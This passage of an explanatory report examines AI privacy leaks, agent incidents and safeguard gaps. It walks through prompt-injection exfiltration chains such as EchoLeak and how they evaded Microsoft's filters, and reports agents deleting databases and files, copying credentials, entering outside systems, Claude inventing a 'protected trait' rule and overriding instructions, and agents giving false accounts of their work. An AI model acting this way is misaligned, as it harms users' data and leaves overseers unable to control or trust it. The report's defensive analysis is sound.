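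In early 2026 this rule failed for e-mails in Sent Items and Drafts. When a user asked Copilot Chat for a summary, the search could pick up labelled e-mails from those folders, and Copilot summarised them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes Microsoft's advisory, CW1226324, in which the company blamed "a code issue". Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Telkom University dates the advisory to 3 February. According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's incident record do not show when the defect began or how many organisations and e-mails it affected.

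Whether this was a leak is debatable. Microsoft's statement, which WFMD reproduces, describes e-mails that users had written themselves and that were stored in their own folders. By that account, the people who saw the summaries already knew what was in the e-mails. TechRadar presumes that Copilot could also read the rest of each thread, including incoming messages, but the user would normally have received those too, so the case is weak evidence that anyone read a stranger's mail. The more plausible danger was that a user would paste a summary into a shared report, where the text might no longer carry the label that had protected the original. The case is good evidence that a retrieval rule can fail silently.

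The label rule itself failed. It has to apply before retrieval and in every folder. A log of each retrieved item and its label would make the fault easy to find, because any labelled item in Copilot's requests would show that the rule had failed. Administrators can also put a harmless labelled test message in each folder and regularly ask Copilot about it.

Even a working permission check can enforce the wrong permissions. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* notes that Copilot retrieves only what a user may already view, but that old sharing settings, public links and oversized groups often allow more than anyone intended. In a fictional sketch on TikTok, an employee asks an assistant for help with her performance goals and it turns up a restructuring plan. Such a plan in a badly shared folder used to be hard to find, but an assistant can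 find it in seconds. The log looks normal in this case because the employee had permission, and the error lies in a sharing setting that may be years old.

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the AI security firm Zenity, says his firm has seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had access to it. He recommends focusing on detecting these leaks, because he compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to "Whac-a-Mole". Zenity has an interest in selling monitoring, and an alert usually arrives after the employee has read the information. But he is right that these systems relied partly on people giving up on tedious searches, which agents can continue without getting tired.

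### Planted text that sends data out

An outsider can use prompt injection to make an assistant send private data out. (Injected instructions can also make an agent delete files or spend money, which is tool misuse.) The best-documented leak of this kind is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists as CVE-2025-32711. The data followed this path:

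1. An outsider sends an employee an e-mail containing instructions. The employee does not need to open it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, and the search adds the e-mail to the context along with private company material.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes some of the private material into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software requests the image automatically, and the request takes the data to the outsider.

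In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation". The breach occurred when the address was sent outside the company. A permission check before retrieval would not have prevented it, because the employee was allowed to read both the e-mail and the company material.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past Microsoft's three other defences on that path. It evaded a classifier for prompt injection and got around a filter that removes links from answers. It also passed a browser rule that limits which sites a page may contact, because the rule checked only the request's first destination. That was a Microsoft service on the approved list, which then fetched the outsider's address.

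Microsoft learned of the weakness in January 2025 and finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the weakness's potential severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Neither score measures how likely an attack was.

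The patch did not end such leaks. In June 2026 Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, described another chain of weaknesses in the same product, which could expose e-mails, files and login codes after a single click. In December Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three more chains that needed no click at all. Each started with a malicious e-mail that the employee did not have to open, but the data left by a different way, according to Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*:

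- Copilot put the data into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, relayed the request to the outside server.
- Copilot saved a file with a data-carrying link in the company's cloud storage. Microsoft's background software followed the link one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, although nobody had opened the file.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server, from an environment that Microsoft's documentation describes as closed to outgoing traffic.

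Simonovich's team reported the chains between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. At least one chain stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft knew about it. The repeated discoveries suggest that Microsoft's earlier fixes blocked particular routes for leaking data but didn't stop the model from treating e-mail text as instructions.

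A useful log would show an item from an outside sender in the context, followed by an outgoing request whose address contains material from a different item. The customer may never see that request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool in which the request left from the service's side, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring could miss it. In ReLeak's cloud-storage chain, the request comes minutes after the conversation and from different software, so an investigator needs an identifier that follows the saved file to connect the two.

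Willison (2025) names three conditions that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them blocks the attack. An office assistant would be of little use without private data or incoming e-mail, so developers mostly restrict how it can send data out.

Data can also leak without a link. Willison describes a demonstration against an AI connection from Atlassian, which makes software for support teams. An outsider submits a support ticket containing planted text. When an employee asks the assistant to process the ticket, the text makes the assistant copy internal data into it, where the outsider can read it. A list of approved addresses doesn't prevent this because the data never go to an unknown website, so a company has to treat every place that outsiders can read as a possible route for leaks.

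### Memory that comes up in the wrong setting

Many assistants save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. At the pharmacy, this could go wrong as follows:

1. In March a customer asks about tablets that prevent HIV infection, and the assistant saves a note.
2. The note stays with her account after the conversation ends.
3. In June her teenage son uses the same account on the family tablet to ask about hay fever medicine, and the software adds the note because it concerns medicines.
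4. The assistant mentions her tablets in its answer.

The same answer would have been helpful if the customer had asked the question herself. An account check cannot prevent this leak, because both conversations belong to the same account. The pharmacy would have to restrict each note to the setting where she gave it, or confirm who is asking before using a sensitive one. The log should record which note entered the context and which conversation it came from.

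The published evidence for this route is weaker than for the other three. The closest case involves Muse, an assistant Meta released in September 2026. Muse displayed a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57 while a Meta employee was discussing fishing weather and tides with it, according to Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages*, which relays a Reuters investigation. The employee said he had never shared any banking information with Muse. Meta suggested that Muse might have invented the figures.

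The balances have at least three possible explanations. They could belong to another user, which would point to a fault like the one at OpenAI in 2023. They could be the employee's own, since Muse had reportedly picked up a Signal message on another employee's phone by capturing notifications. Or Muse could have made them up. The exact cents don't show that the balances are real, because a model can invent $2,722.58 as easily as $2,700. The employee can check whether he has those accounts, and Meta can check whether the figures were in the assembled context. If they were, their source should identify the owner; otherwise, the model generated them.

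Outsiders can also plant instructions in an assistant's memory. In August 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a set of weaknesses mainly in the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. A prepared web page could add instructions to Copilot's memory and influence later conversations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot, il bug CoSnitch svelato dall’assistente stesso*. Changing the password or revoking access did not delete these instructions. Someone who suspects such an attack will probably change the password first, so users need to be able to see and clear what an assistant has saved. Microsoft had applied its fixes by 18 August.

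### Why output filters miss these leaks

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes, "Your antidepressants are ready to collect." The message is helpful if the patient reads it, but it breaches her confidentiality if her neighbour does. A filter that checks only the text must treat both cases the same way, so it either blocks the message to the patient or lets it through to the neighbour. A better classifier would have the same problem, because the text doesn't show who will read it.

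Filters can still catch a few leaks. The pharmacy could block every full card number, since nobody needs to see one in a chat. It could also compare any name in the answer with the name of the logged-in customer, but that is already a partial permission check, because it uses the reader's identity. The comparison would also miss an answer that reveals a diagnosis without naming anyone. When planted text causes the leak, the data may be inside a web address, in a form that a filter for ordinary sentences does not recognise.

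Controls that take account of the reader or the destination are more dependable, but each of them covers only some of the routes:

| Route | Permission check before retrieval | Separation between customers | Limits on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache or session fault | Helps only if the software also checks the record it receives | Stops leaks between companies | No help |
| Ignored permission or label | Stops it, if the settings are right | No help within one company | No help |
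| Planted text | No help, since the user may read everything | Little help | Stops it, if every exit is covered |
| Misplaced memory | No help on a shared account | No help on a shared account | No help |

Separation is strongest when each customer has a separate store and separate keys, because a faulty query then finds no other customer's data to return. With one shared store, separation depends on every query including the right customer number, and a programmer may leave it out of one. Separate stores cost more to run, and they do not protect one employee's data from another employee of the same company.

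Checking permissions when the software assembles the context is not enough if the answer then goes to other people. An answer may combine several items, so the people who may safely read it are those who may read all of them:

$$A(y) = \bigcap_{d \in C} A(d)$$

Suppose pharmacists and managers can read a note about a recalled batch, while managers and the personnel office can read the staff rota. If the assistant is given both to write a summary, only managers should receive it. Posting the summary in a channel for all pharmacists can leak the rota, even if the manager who asked for it had permission to read both documents. This rule is strict because it applies even when the model used only the note. But software cannot reliably tell which items influenced an answer, so a looser rule would rely on guesswork.

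### How much security reports reveal about actual use

Security reports are strong evidence that private data can leak by a particular route, because the researchers carry out the attack on a real product, often with test accounts. Security companies have a commercial reason to make their findings sound alarming, but Microsoft patched the weaknesses in these cases, which supports the claim that they existed.

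These reports reveal much less about how often anyone has used a route. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild. Simonovich's team knows of no real attacks using ReLeak, and Varonis found no trace of any using CoSnitch. This is reassuring only to the extent that an attack would have left a trace that someone looked for. CoSnitch's requests to connected services such as Gmail came from a properly authorised account, so those services' logs would have looked normal. Microsoft can search for traces better than its customers can, but outsiders cannot check how thoroughly it searched.

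The numbers for accidental leaks have a similar weakness, because they don't measure how many people's data a stranger read. OpenAI's 1.2% is the share of subscribers whose payment details someone could have seen, and Asana's 1,000 is the number of customers who used the faulty feature.

A study by HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, tested whether strangers use secrets sent to AI services. According to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*, Moore sent nearly two million requests to such services between July and November 2026, each containing a unique fake secret, such as a web address or a login. Strangers opened some of the addresses and tried some of the logins, in several cases within hours. One address received a visit from China 24 days after Moore first sent it. Some addresses had visitors days later even though they were sent with a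 "zero retention" setting that was supposed to prevent storage.

These secrets leaked from the text of requests, not through a model's answer. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Dragos found evidence of break-ins at hosting companies and of unauthorised access by the marketplaces that pass requests on. An operator can therefore check every permission correctly and still lose the whole context to a supplier. The study shows that strangers used such data, but it does not give a rate for ordinary customers, who may use different services from the ones Moore tested.

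A company could use the same method to look for leaks like EchoLeak by putting a unique fake login in each of 1,000 mailboxes. Suppose nobody tries any of these logins for a year. If the mailboxes are independent and every thief tries the logins they steal, the company can be 95% confident that thieves reached fewer than about 0.3% of such mailboxes that year ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$). The assumption that every thief tries the logins is the doubtful one, because a competitor who wants the price list may read it and ignore the login.

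## Incident investigations: agents that misuse their tools

An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. An agent can delete a company's database in a second, with no attacker and no unusual request, and then give its user a false account of what happened. In one respect such incidents are easier to investigate than bad advice, because each tool call is a separate event. If the software logged the call, an investigator can see exactly what call the model made and when.

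### What happens in a tool call

Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy's assistant, "Please cancel the refill I ordered this morning." The call goes through four steps:

1. The context lists the available functions and the details, called arguments, that each one needs. The model chooses a function and fills in its arguments, for example `cancel_refill(order=4471)`.
2. Ordinary software reads this text and runs the function under some account, often a single account that the assistant uses for all customers.
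3. The order system checks whether that account may cancel orders, then cancels the order.
4. The result returns to the context as text, and the model either answers the customer or makes another call.

The check in step 3 uses only the account's permissions, not the conversation. If the account may cancel any order, the system will cancel whichever order the model names. The software can therefore permit an action that no person authorised, and most of the harm in the cases below happened this way.

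| Failure | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The assistant closes the customer's account instead of cancelling the refill |
| Wrong argument | It cancels order 4417, which belongs to someone else |
| Misread permission | The customer writes "sort out my refills", and it cancels three of them |
| Unrequested extra action | It cancels the refill, then deletes the stored prescription to tidy up |
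| Action prompted by outside text | A supplier's page advises cancelling old orders, and it does so |

An investigator can find a wrong tool or argument by comparing the call with the request, provided the log includes the model's original text, since a faulty gateway may have garbled any later version. Showing that an agent misread its permissions is harder, because people give vague instructions and may disagree afterwards about what they allowed.

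Coding agents can do more damage because their main tool is usually a command line. A pharmacy can leave "delete all orders" off its agent's list of functions, but an agent with a command line can run any command its account permits. OpenAI listed file systems, version control and package managers among the tools coding agents can use in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, and warned that this access brings high-impact failures as well as productivity.

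### The Replit database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software founders, spent nine days using Replit's AI agent to build a web app around a database of business contacts. Replit is a platform for writing and hosting software. Lemkin had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes a more specific instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code, and during the freeze it deleted the production database, the live one holding the app's real data.

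*Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* explains that the agent could reach that database because Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and kept the data there too. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development, where programmers try out changes, had deleted production data. He called this "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had "panicked". AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* also lists fabricated test results and fake data among the agent's outputs. When Lemkin asked about a rollback, the agent replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduces. But Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, said that a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin performed the rollback despite the agent's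 claim and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces another post, in which Lemkin wrote that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" even before the deletion. A freeze typed into a chat, like a rule in the system prompt, does not control access, so the agent's account kept the same permissions.

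Replit's repairs changed what the agent could do. According to Fortune (2025), the company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without touching live code. Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's screenshots and the agent's explanations, so it is still uncertain which command did the damage and what the model had read just before writing it.

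### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

A year later, OpenAI warned of similar behaviour before any customer complained. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the model on 9 July, stated that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, though the absolute rates were still low. This was partly because the model tended to assume an action was allowed unless somebody had explicitly and unambiguously forbidden it.

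The card describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user authorised Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3 (simulated computers that run on a shared server). Sol couldn't find those machines where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and stopped when the user objected. In another session, a user asked Sol only to keep a job running, and Sol copied stored login credentials from one machine to another to do so.

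To estimate how often such things happen, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue internal coding sessions from their opening parts, while another model simulated the tools' replies. A monitor graded the final turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol reached that level more often than GPT-5.5. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a grader had to pick the genuine session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

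OpenAI had also changed how it guarded against data loss. It added cautious instructions to the prompts of earlier models, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without such instructions. On a test of whether a model overwrites a user's changes while doing another task, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5. The test covered edits to a project, not the deletion of a whole home folder, so the result doesn't show that dropping the instructions caused the later deletions.

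Three reports became well known within days of the launch:

- On 10 July the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer gave Sol a clean-up task on his Mac. He was using Ultra, a mode with high autonomy. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent that was reviewing the work ran a command that deleted his home folder, and he stopped it only after it had removed most of his files.
- Three days later the developer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had emptied his production database. The model wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.
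- Joey Kudish reported that Sol had deleted files it should not have touched. He recovered them from backups.

Shumer and Lemos were less fortunate than Kudish, at least at first. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the two developers complained of irreversible losses. The command run on Shumer's Mac bypasses the Trash.

### A wrong argument or a misread permission?

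On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding tool Codex, explained what the company had found in "a handful" of reports of deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said they happened most often in full access mode, with no sandbox (a barrier that limits which files and networks a program can reach) and no automatic review of risky commands. The model tried to use `$HOME` for a temporary folder and then deleted the user's real home folder, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

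`$HOME` is a variable, a name that the computer replaces with a value, here the location of the user's personal files. The mistake probably went roughly like this:

1. The model needs a scratch folder, so it temporarily sets `$HOME` to a new, empty one.
2. When it has finished, it writes a command to delete `$HOME`.
3. The temporary value no longer applies, perhaps because the command runs in a fresh session, and `$HOME` again means the user's personal folder.

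So the wrong argument came from a sensible plan to delete temporary files. Someone reading the command quickly might have approved it, especially if they had just watched the model create the scratch folder. A new variable with its own name would have been safer, because it would normally have had no value in a fresh session.

This explanation fits Shumer's case well but not Lemos's. Integration tests, which check whether several parts of a program work together, often start by emptying the database so that each run begins from the same state. That is harmless on a test database, but Sol made the error of running them where they could reach live data, and `$HOME` need not have been involved. The case of the virtual machines inside OpenAI differs from both, because Sol detected that it lacked the names the user had given and chose others. Checking the target of a deletion would help with Shumer's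 kind of error, but it would do little when a model has found the machine it is about to delete and wrongly treats the deletion as permitted.

Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that the cases prove the value of sandboxes, since no reported deletion happened with Codex's sandbox or approval settings in place. The absence of such reports is good evidence that those protections help, but Vaughan's claim goes further than that of Sottiaux, who wrote only that deletions happened "most commonly" without them. The comparison also doesn't account for how many jobs ran with and without the protections. If people who run long, risky jobs tend to choose full access, they would report more deletions even if the sandbox were weak. A sandbox that lets the agent write to the project folder also cannot stop it from deleting the project.

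In August OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables in this way, tightened its automatic checks on dangerous deletion commands, and added safety training, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that Codex now verifies the target of every deletion command before running it.

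Users have reported similar damage with models before and after GPT-5.6, though nobody seems to have verified these reports. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of a GPT-5.4 model reports asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project and losing about 700 GB from across the drive. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd*, posted by November 2026, lasertiger says a simple request to GPT-6 Sol ended with damaged system software and cost more than $10,000. If the reports are accurate, the `$HOME` repair removed only one cause of a broader problem.

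### Actions that reached outsiders

Unlike Lemkin and Shumer, the people who ran DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had not chosen to use an agent. The site had received about 20 edits in ten years when OpenAI's agents began writing to it on 24 May 2026. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective later counted roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and links.

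Nobody had asked the agents to publish anything, but web access intended for reading often allows writing too, and a public wiki accepts contributions from strangers. OpenAI advises its Codex customers to limit agents to trusted sites and to "safe HTTP methods", the kinds of web request that normally only fetch a page. Such limits might have prevented most of the posts.

A volunteer moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages, and the agents posted backups. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. The public learned of the incident in September, when the researchers published pages they had rebuilt from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI said it had treated such behaviour as a research matter, not a security incident. It has since promised a disclosure framework and published six further reports, as CBS News' *OpenAI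 reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes.

Also in June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Reading a file can't be undone the way a moderator can delete an unwanted post. OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian authorities mattered because they could not check their logs or warn anyone until they knew about the access.

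In July, during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models also gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. It searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases but missed the fourth at first because it had overlooked a set of sessions with internet access.

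Outside text can prompt an unauthorised action even if its author means no harm. In an internal test that thezvi discusses, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed a public project's ordinary instructions for contributors and published the results in that project. Six later record-setting entries in the project built on that contribution, so removing the original would have achieved little. Sol scored 0.910 on a test of resistance to planted instructions in search results and function outputs, up from 0.697 for GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's system card. But that test uses deliberate attacks, and a model could do well on it and still mistake ordinary contributor guidelines for its own instructions.

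### The dispute over Claude's quiet changes

The sabotage complaints of late November 2026 included reports that Claude had changed users' work without telling them. They spread widely through a TechCrunch article that outlets in several countries relayed. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports a claim by Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who has done contract work for Anthropic, that Claude sabotages AI research at every stage and calls each problem a mistake when challenged. An artist called Astropulse posted sprites from two image models. The one he had built with Claude's help still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. The comparison shows that one project went badly, but an ordinary bug could produce the same images.

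Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, published much more detail. His timeline draws on Claude's work logs, Slack messages and code history, and Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) sets it out:

| Date | Events, according to Keeper |
|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer asks Claude to test every preference about looks that members list, including skin tone |
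| 20 October | The machine-learning lead says to keep each one unless it hurts accuracy, and Claude agrees. Within two hours, one helper agent has shelved ethnicity as a "protected trait" and another has added skin tone |
| 22 October | Claude tells the engineer that skin-tone preferences will stay. A review agent recommends that a human decide, but the agent fixing the code deletes them |
| 19 November | Claude drafts a message telling the lead that every preference is included |
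| 20 November | A different agent, on a new task, repeats that "skin tone is protected" |

Keeper estimates that about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences completely. In nearly a quarter of these cases, the code also discarded something unrelated to skin tone. When a member asked for "light skin and blue eyes", the code dropped the eye color too, because it discarded any preference that mentioned skin tone.

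Anthropic denied that it had trained Claude for sabotage and blamed some of the complaints on Claude's habit of sticking to rules it makes for itself in long tasks. Its spokesman, Edwin Arbus, said the company sees this habit in its own work and in models such as Opus 5.5, which did not go through the training that limited Fable 5.2's AI research abilities. The record of Keeper's code change lists Opus 5.5 as co-author, so the limits on Fable 5.2 are a poor explanation for what happened there.

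Keeper's timeline fits Anthropic's account in another way. A helper wrote down a rule, the rule stayed in the project's records, and a month later an agent with a new task treated it as settled. This could happen without any agent having a hidden aim. The same code also dropped preferences for features that Keeper's model didn't track, such as freckles, so it looks more like a crude filter than a careful attempt to impose a view.

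The explanation covers how the rule persisted but not where it came from. Claude may have learned from its training data that ethnicity is a protected characteristic in hiring or housing and applied the idea to dating, though this is a guess. The explanation also doesn't account for the reassuring messages to staff. These were coordination errors if the agent that wrote them had not received the helpers' decisions in its context, and false statements about its own work if it had. Keeper's logs could settle this, but the published exhibits are redacted excerpts, and Keeper used Neon to summarise the timeline.

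A developer's denial that it deliberately trained a model to sabotage work does not rule out sabotage, because a model trained for other purposes can still behave this way in some circumstances. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental scenarios in which frontier models sabotaged code. The practical damage to the customer is similar whether or not the developer intended the behaviour.

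### Why asking the model for its motive proves little

After the deletion at Replit, Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already stated what the agent had done wrong, so the most likely reply was to agree. A model explains a past action by generating a plausible continuation of the text in its context. That text may no longer include the reasoning that preceded the action, and when several agents are at work, the one answering may not be the one that acted. "Panicked" is a word a person would use after such a mistake, and it isn't evidence of what happened inside the model. Lemkin could, however, test the agent's claim about the rollback, which was false.

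Asking a second model has the same weakness if the question is leading. Kozloski said that he simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one codebase in 1,000 contains real sabotage, that an auditor asked this question finds it in 90% of those, and that it also reports "sabotage" in 30% of codebases with ordinary bugs. If all the other codebases have such bugs, the chance that a positive finding is correct is

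$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.3} \approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3%. Kozloski could have learned more by giving Neon changes written by people and by several models, without labels, and asking for a list of faults. Repeated runs of the original task would help too. If Claude dropped skin tone but kept eye colour in most runs, and did so for a clothing shop as well as a matchmaker, a general rule about protected traits would be a better explanation than hostility to Keeper.

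Reasoning the model wrote before acting is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. OpenAI found that Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly in its reasoning than GPT-5.5 did, which makes them easier for a monitor to detect. The reasoning may still be incomplete, but the tool call and its arguments show the action the model requested from the software.

### Which safeguards held

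An instruction in the prompt acts earliest, when the model is choosing what to do. It is the weakest protection because the model can ignore or misread it, and it failed at Replit and at Keeper. Requests for confirmation come next. If the model decides when to ask, confirmation is only another instruction. Sol substituted three virtual machines without asking, and at Keeper one agent recommended a human decision and another went ahead without one. The model cannot skip confirmation if the software holds every dangerous call until a person approves it.

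People can still approve a bad tool call. A pharmacist who confirms 300 calls a day, of which one in 3,000 is wrong, will see a bad one every ten days on average, and by then will probably be clicking "yes" from habit. Developers have a reason to ask for fewer confirmations, and OpenAI's evaluations also count needless ones as a fault. The pharmacy would do better to require approval only for actions it cannot reverse.

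Narrow permissions and separate test data act when the software runs the call, so they work even if the model has misunderstood everything. Reversible actions and backups help after the damage. A rough formula shows how these protections differ:

$$D = n\,p\,\big[(1-r)\,L + r\,c\big]$$

Here $D$ is the expected daily damage, $n$ the number of calls, $p$ the chance that a call is harmful, $r$ the chance that the pharmacy can undo it, $L$ the cost if it can't and $c$ the cost of undoing it. Suppose the assistant edits 5,000 records a day and one edit in 10,000 is wrong. A permanent loss costs $2,000 and a repair $10. If the pharmacy can't undo any errors, the expected damage is $1,000 a day. A better prompt that halves the error rate reduces it to $500. If the error rate stays the same but the pharmacy can undo 99% of the errors, the expected damage falls to about $15 a day. Narrow permissions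 mostly reduce $L$, since an assistant that can edit only one customer's records cannot damage other customers' records.

| Case | What failed or was missing | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The freeze was only text, and the agent could reach live data | Rollback |
| Shumer's Mac | No sandbox | He stopped the command partway |
| Lemos's database | Tests could reach live data | No known safeguard |
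| Kudish's files | No sandbox, by Vaughan's account | Backups |
| OpenAI's virtual machines | Sol substituted names without asking | The user objected |
| DSEwiki | Agents with a reading task could write | A moderator and the edit history |
| Keeper | Instructions, and a review agent's advice to ask a human | Code history, once staff looked |

Backups saved Kudish's files, but they help only if the agent cannot delete them too. Replit's agent wrongly claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database, but with broader permissions it could have done so. The pharmacy should therefore keep its backups under an account that the assistant can't use. It can also delay deletion by marking a prescription as deleted and removing it permanently a month later. Neither measure helps once a parcel of the wrong tablets has left the building, so the pharmacy also needs a person to approve the order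 before the software sends it.

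## Court cases, regulators and outside tests: safeguards that did not stop harm

After a death or a serious injury, courts and regulators ask which safeguards the company had and why they did not prevent it. "The guardrail failed" can describe five different situations, and each needs its own repair:

| Kind of gap | At the pharmacy | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule permits the harm | The rules let the assistant plan a dose reduction if the customer insists | Change the rule |
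| No check covers the product, language, medium or age group | The dose check reads English text, and the customer sends a voice message in Polish | Extend the check |
| The check runs but misses | The classifier rates "I won't need refills after Friday" as harmless | Retrain it or lower its threshold |
| The check detects the harm, but nothing follows | The message gets a high risk score in a log that nobody reads | Attach an action to the score |
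| The check fails and lets everything through | The classifier's server stops responding, and the software sends answers unchecked | Hold answers until the check works again |

A transcript shows the harmful answer but not the checks behind it, so the customer's family or their lawyer cannot tell several of these gaps apart. To do that, an investigator needs to know whether the check ran, what score it produced and what the software did with the score.

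Engineers call the last kind *failing open*. The pharmacy could make its system fail closed instead, but then a parent whose child has swallowed tablets would get no answer during an outage. None of the cases below clearly shows a system failing open. Such failures may be rare, or people outside the company may mistake them for ordinary misses.

### Why coverage can matter more than accuracy

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier sees 90% of the traffic, including 900 of the harmful conversations, and catches 95% of the harm it sees. If $H$ is the number of harmful conversations, $c$ the share of them that the classifier sees and $r$ the share it catches among those, the number it misses is

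$$H(1 - c\,r) = 1000 \times (1 - 0.9 \times 0.95) = 145$$

Only 45 of these got past the classifier. The other 100 never reached it, perhaps because they took place in a new voice product that nobody had connected to it.

The classifier also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations it sees, that makes about 9,000 false alarms against 855 catches, so roughly eleven of every twelve alarms are false. The operator could add a second classifier that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, or it could connect the first one to the remaining traffic:

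| Setup | Harmful conversations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier on 90% of traffic | 145 | about 9,000 |
| Two independent classifiers on the same 90% | about 102 | about 18,000 |
| One classifier on all traffic | 50 | about 10,000 |

If either classifier can raise an alarm, adding the second catches about 43 more harmful conversations and doubles the false alarms. Full coverage catches 95 more and adds about 1,000 false alarms. In practice, the second classifier would probably do worse, because developers tend to train such models on similar examples, so the models miss similar things.

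The unchecked 10% of traffic may also be unusually risky. If it contained 30% of the harm, the single classifier would miss 335 harmful conversations. A company that reports only its classifier's accuracy on the conversations it checks would not notice the harm in the unchecked traffic.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family see signs of his plans, and offered to draft a suicide note.

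*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the family's claim that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The weekly number allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to over 20 by April, and ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded the teen's age. If these claims are right, the systems detected the risk but OpenAI did not respond adequately. Even a crude rule, such as requiring human review after ten flagged messages in a week, would have been triggered. The family also argues that OpenAI knew how to stop a conversation, because it blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

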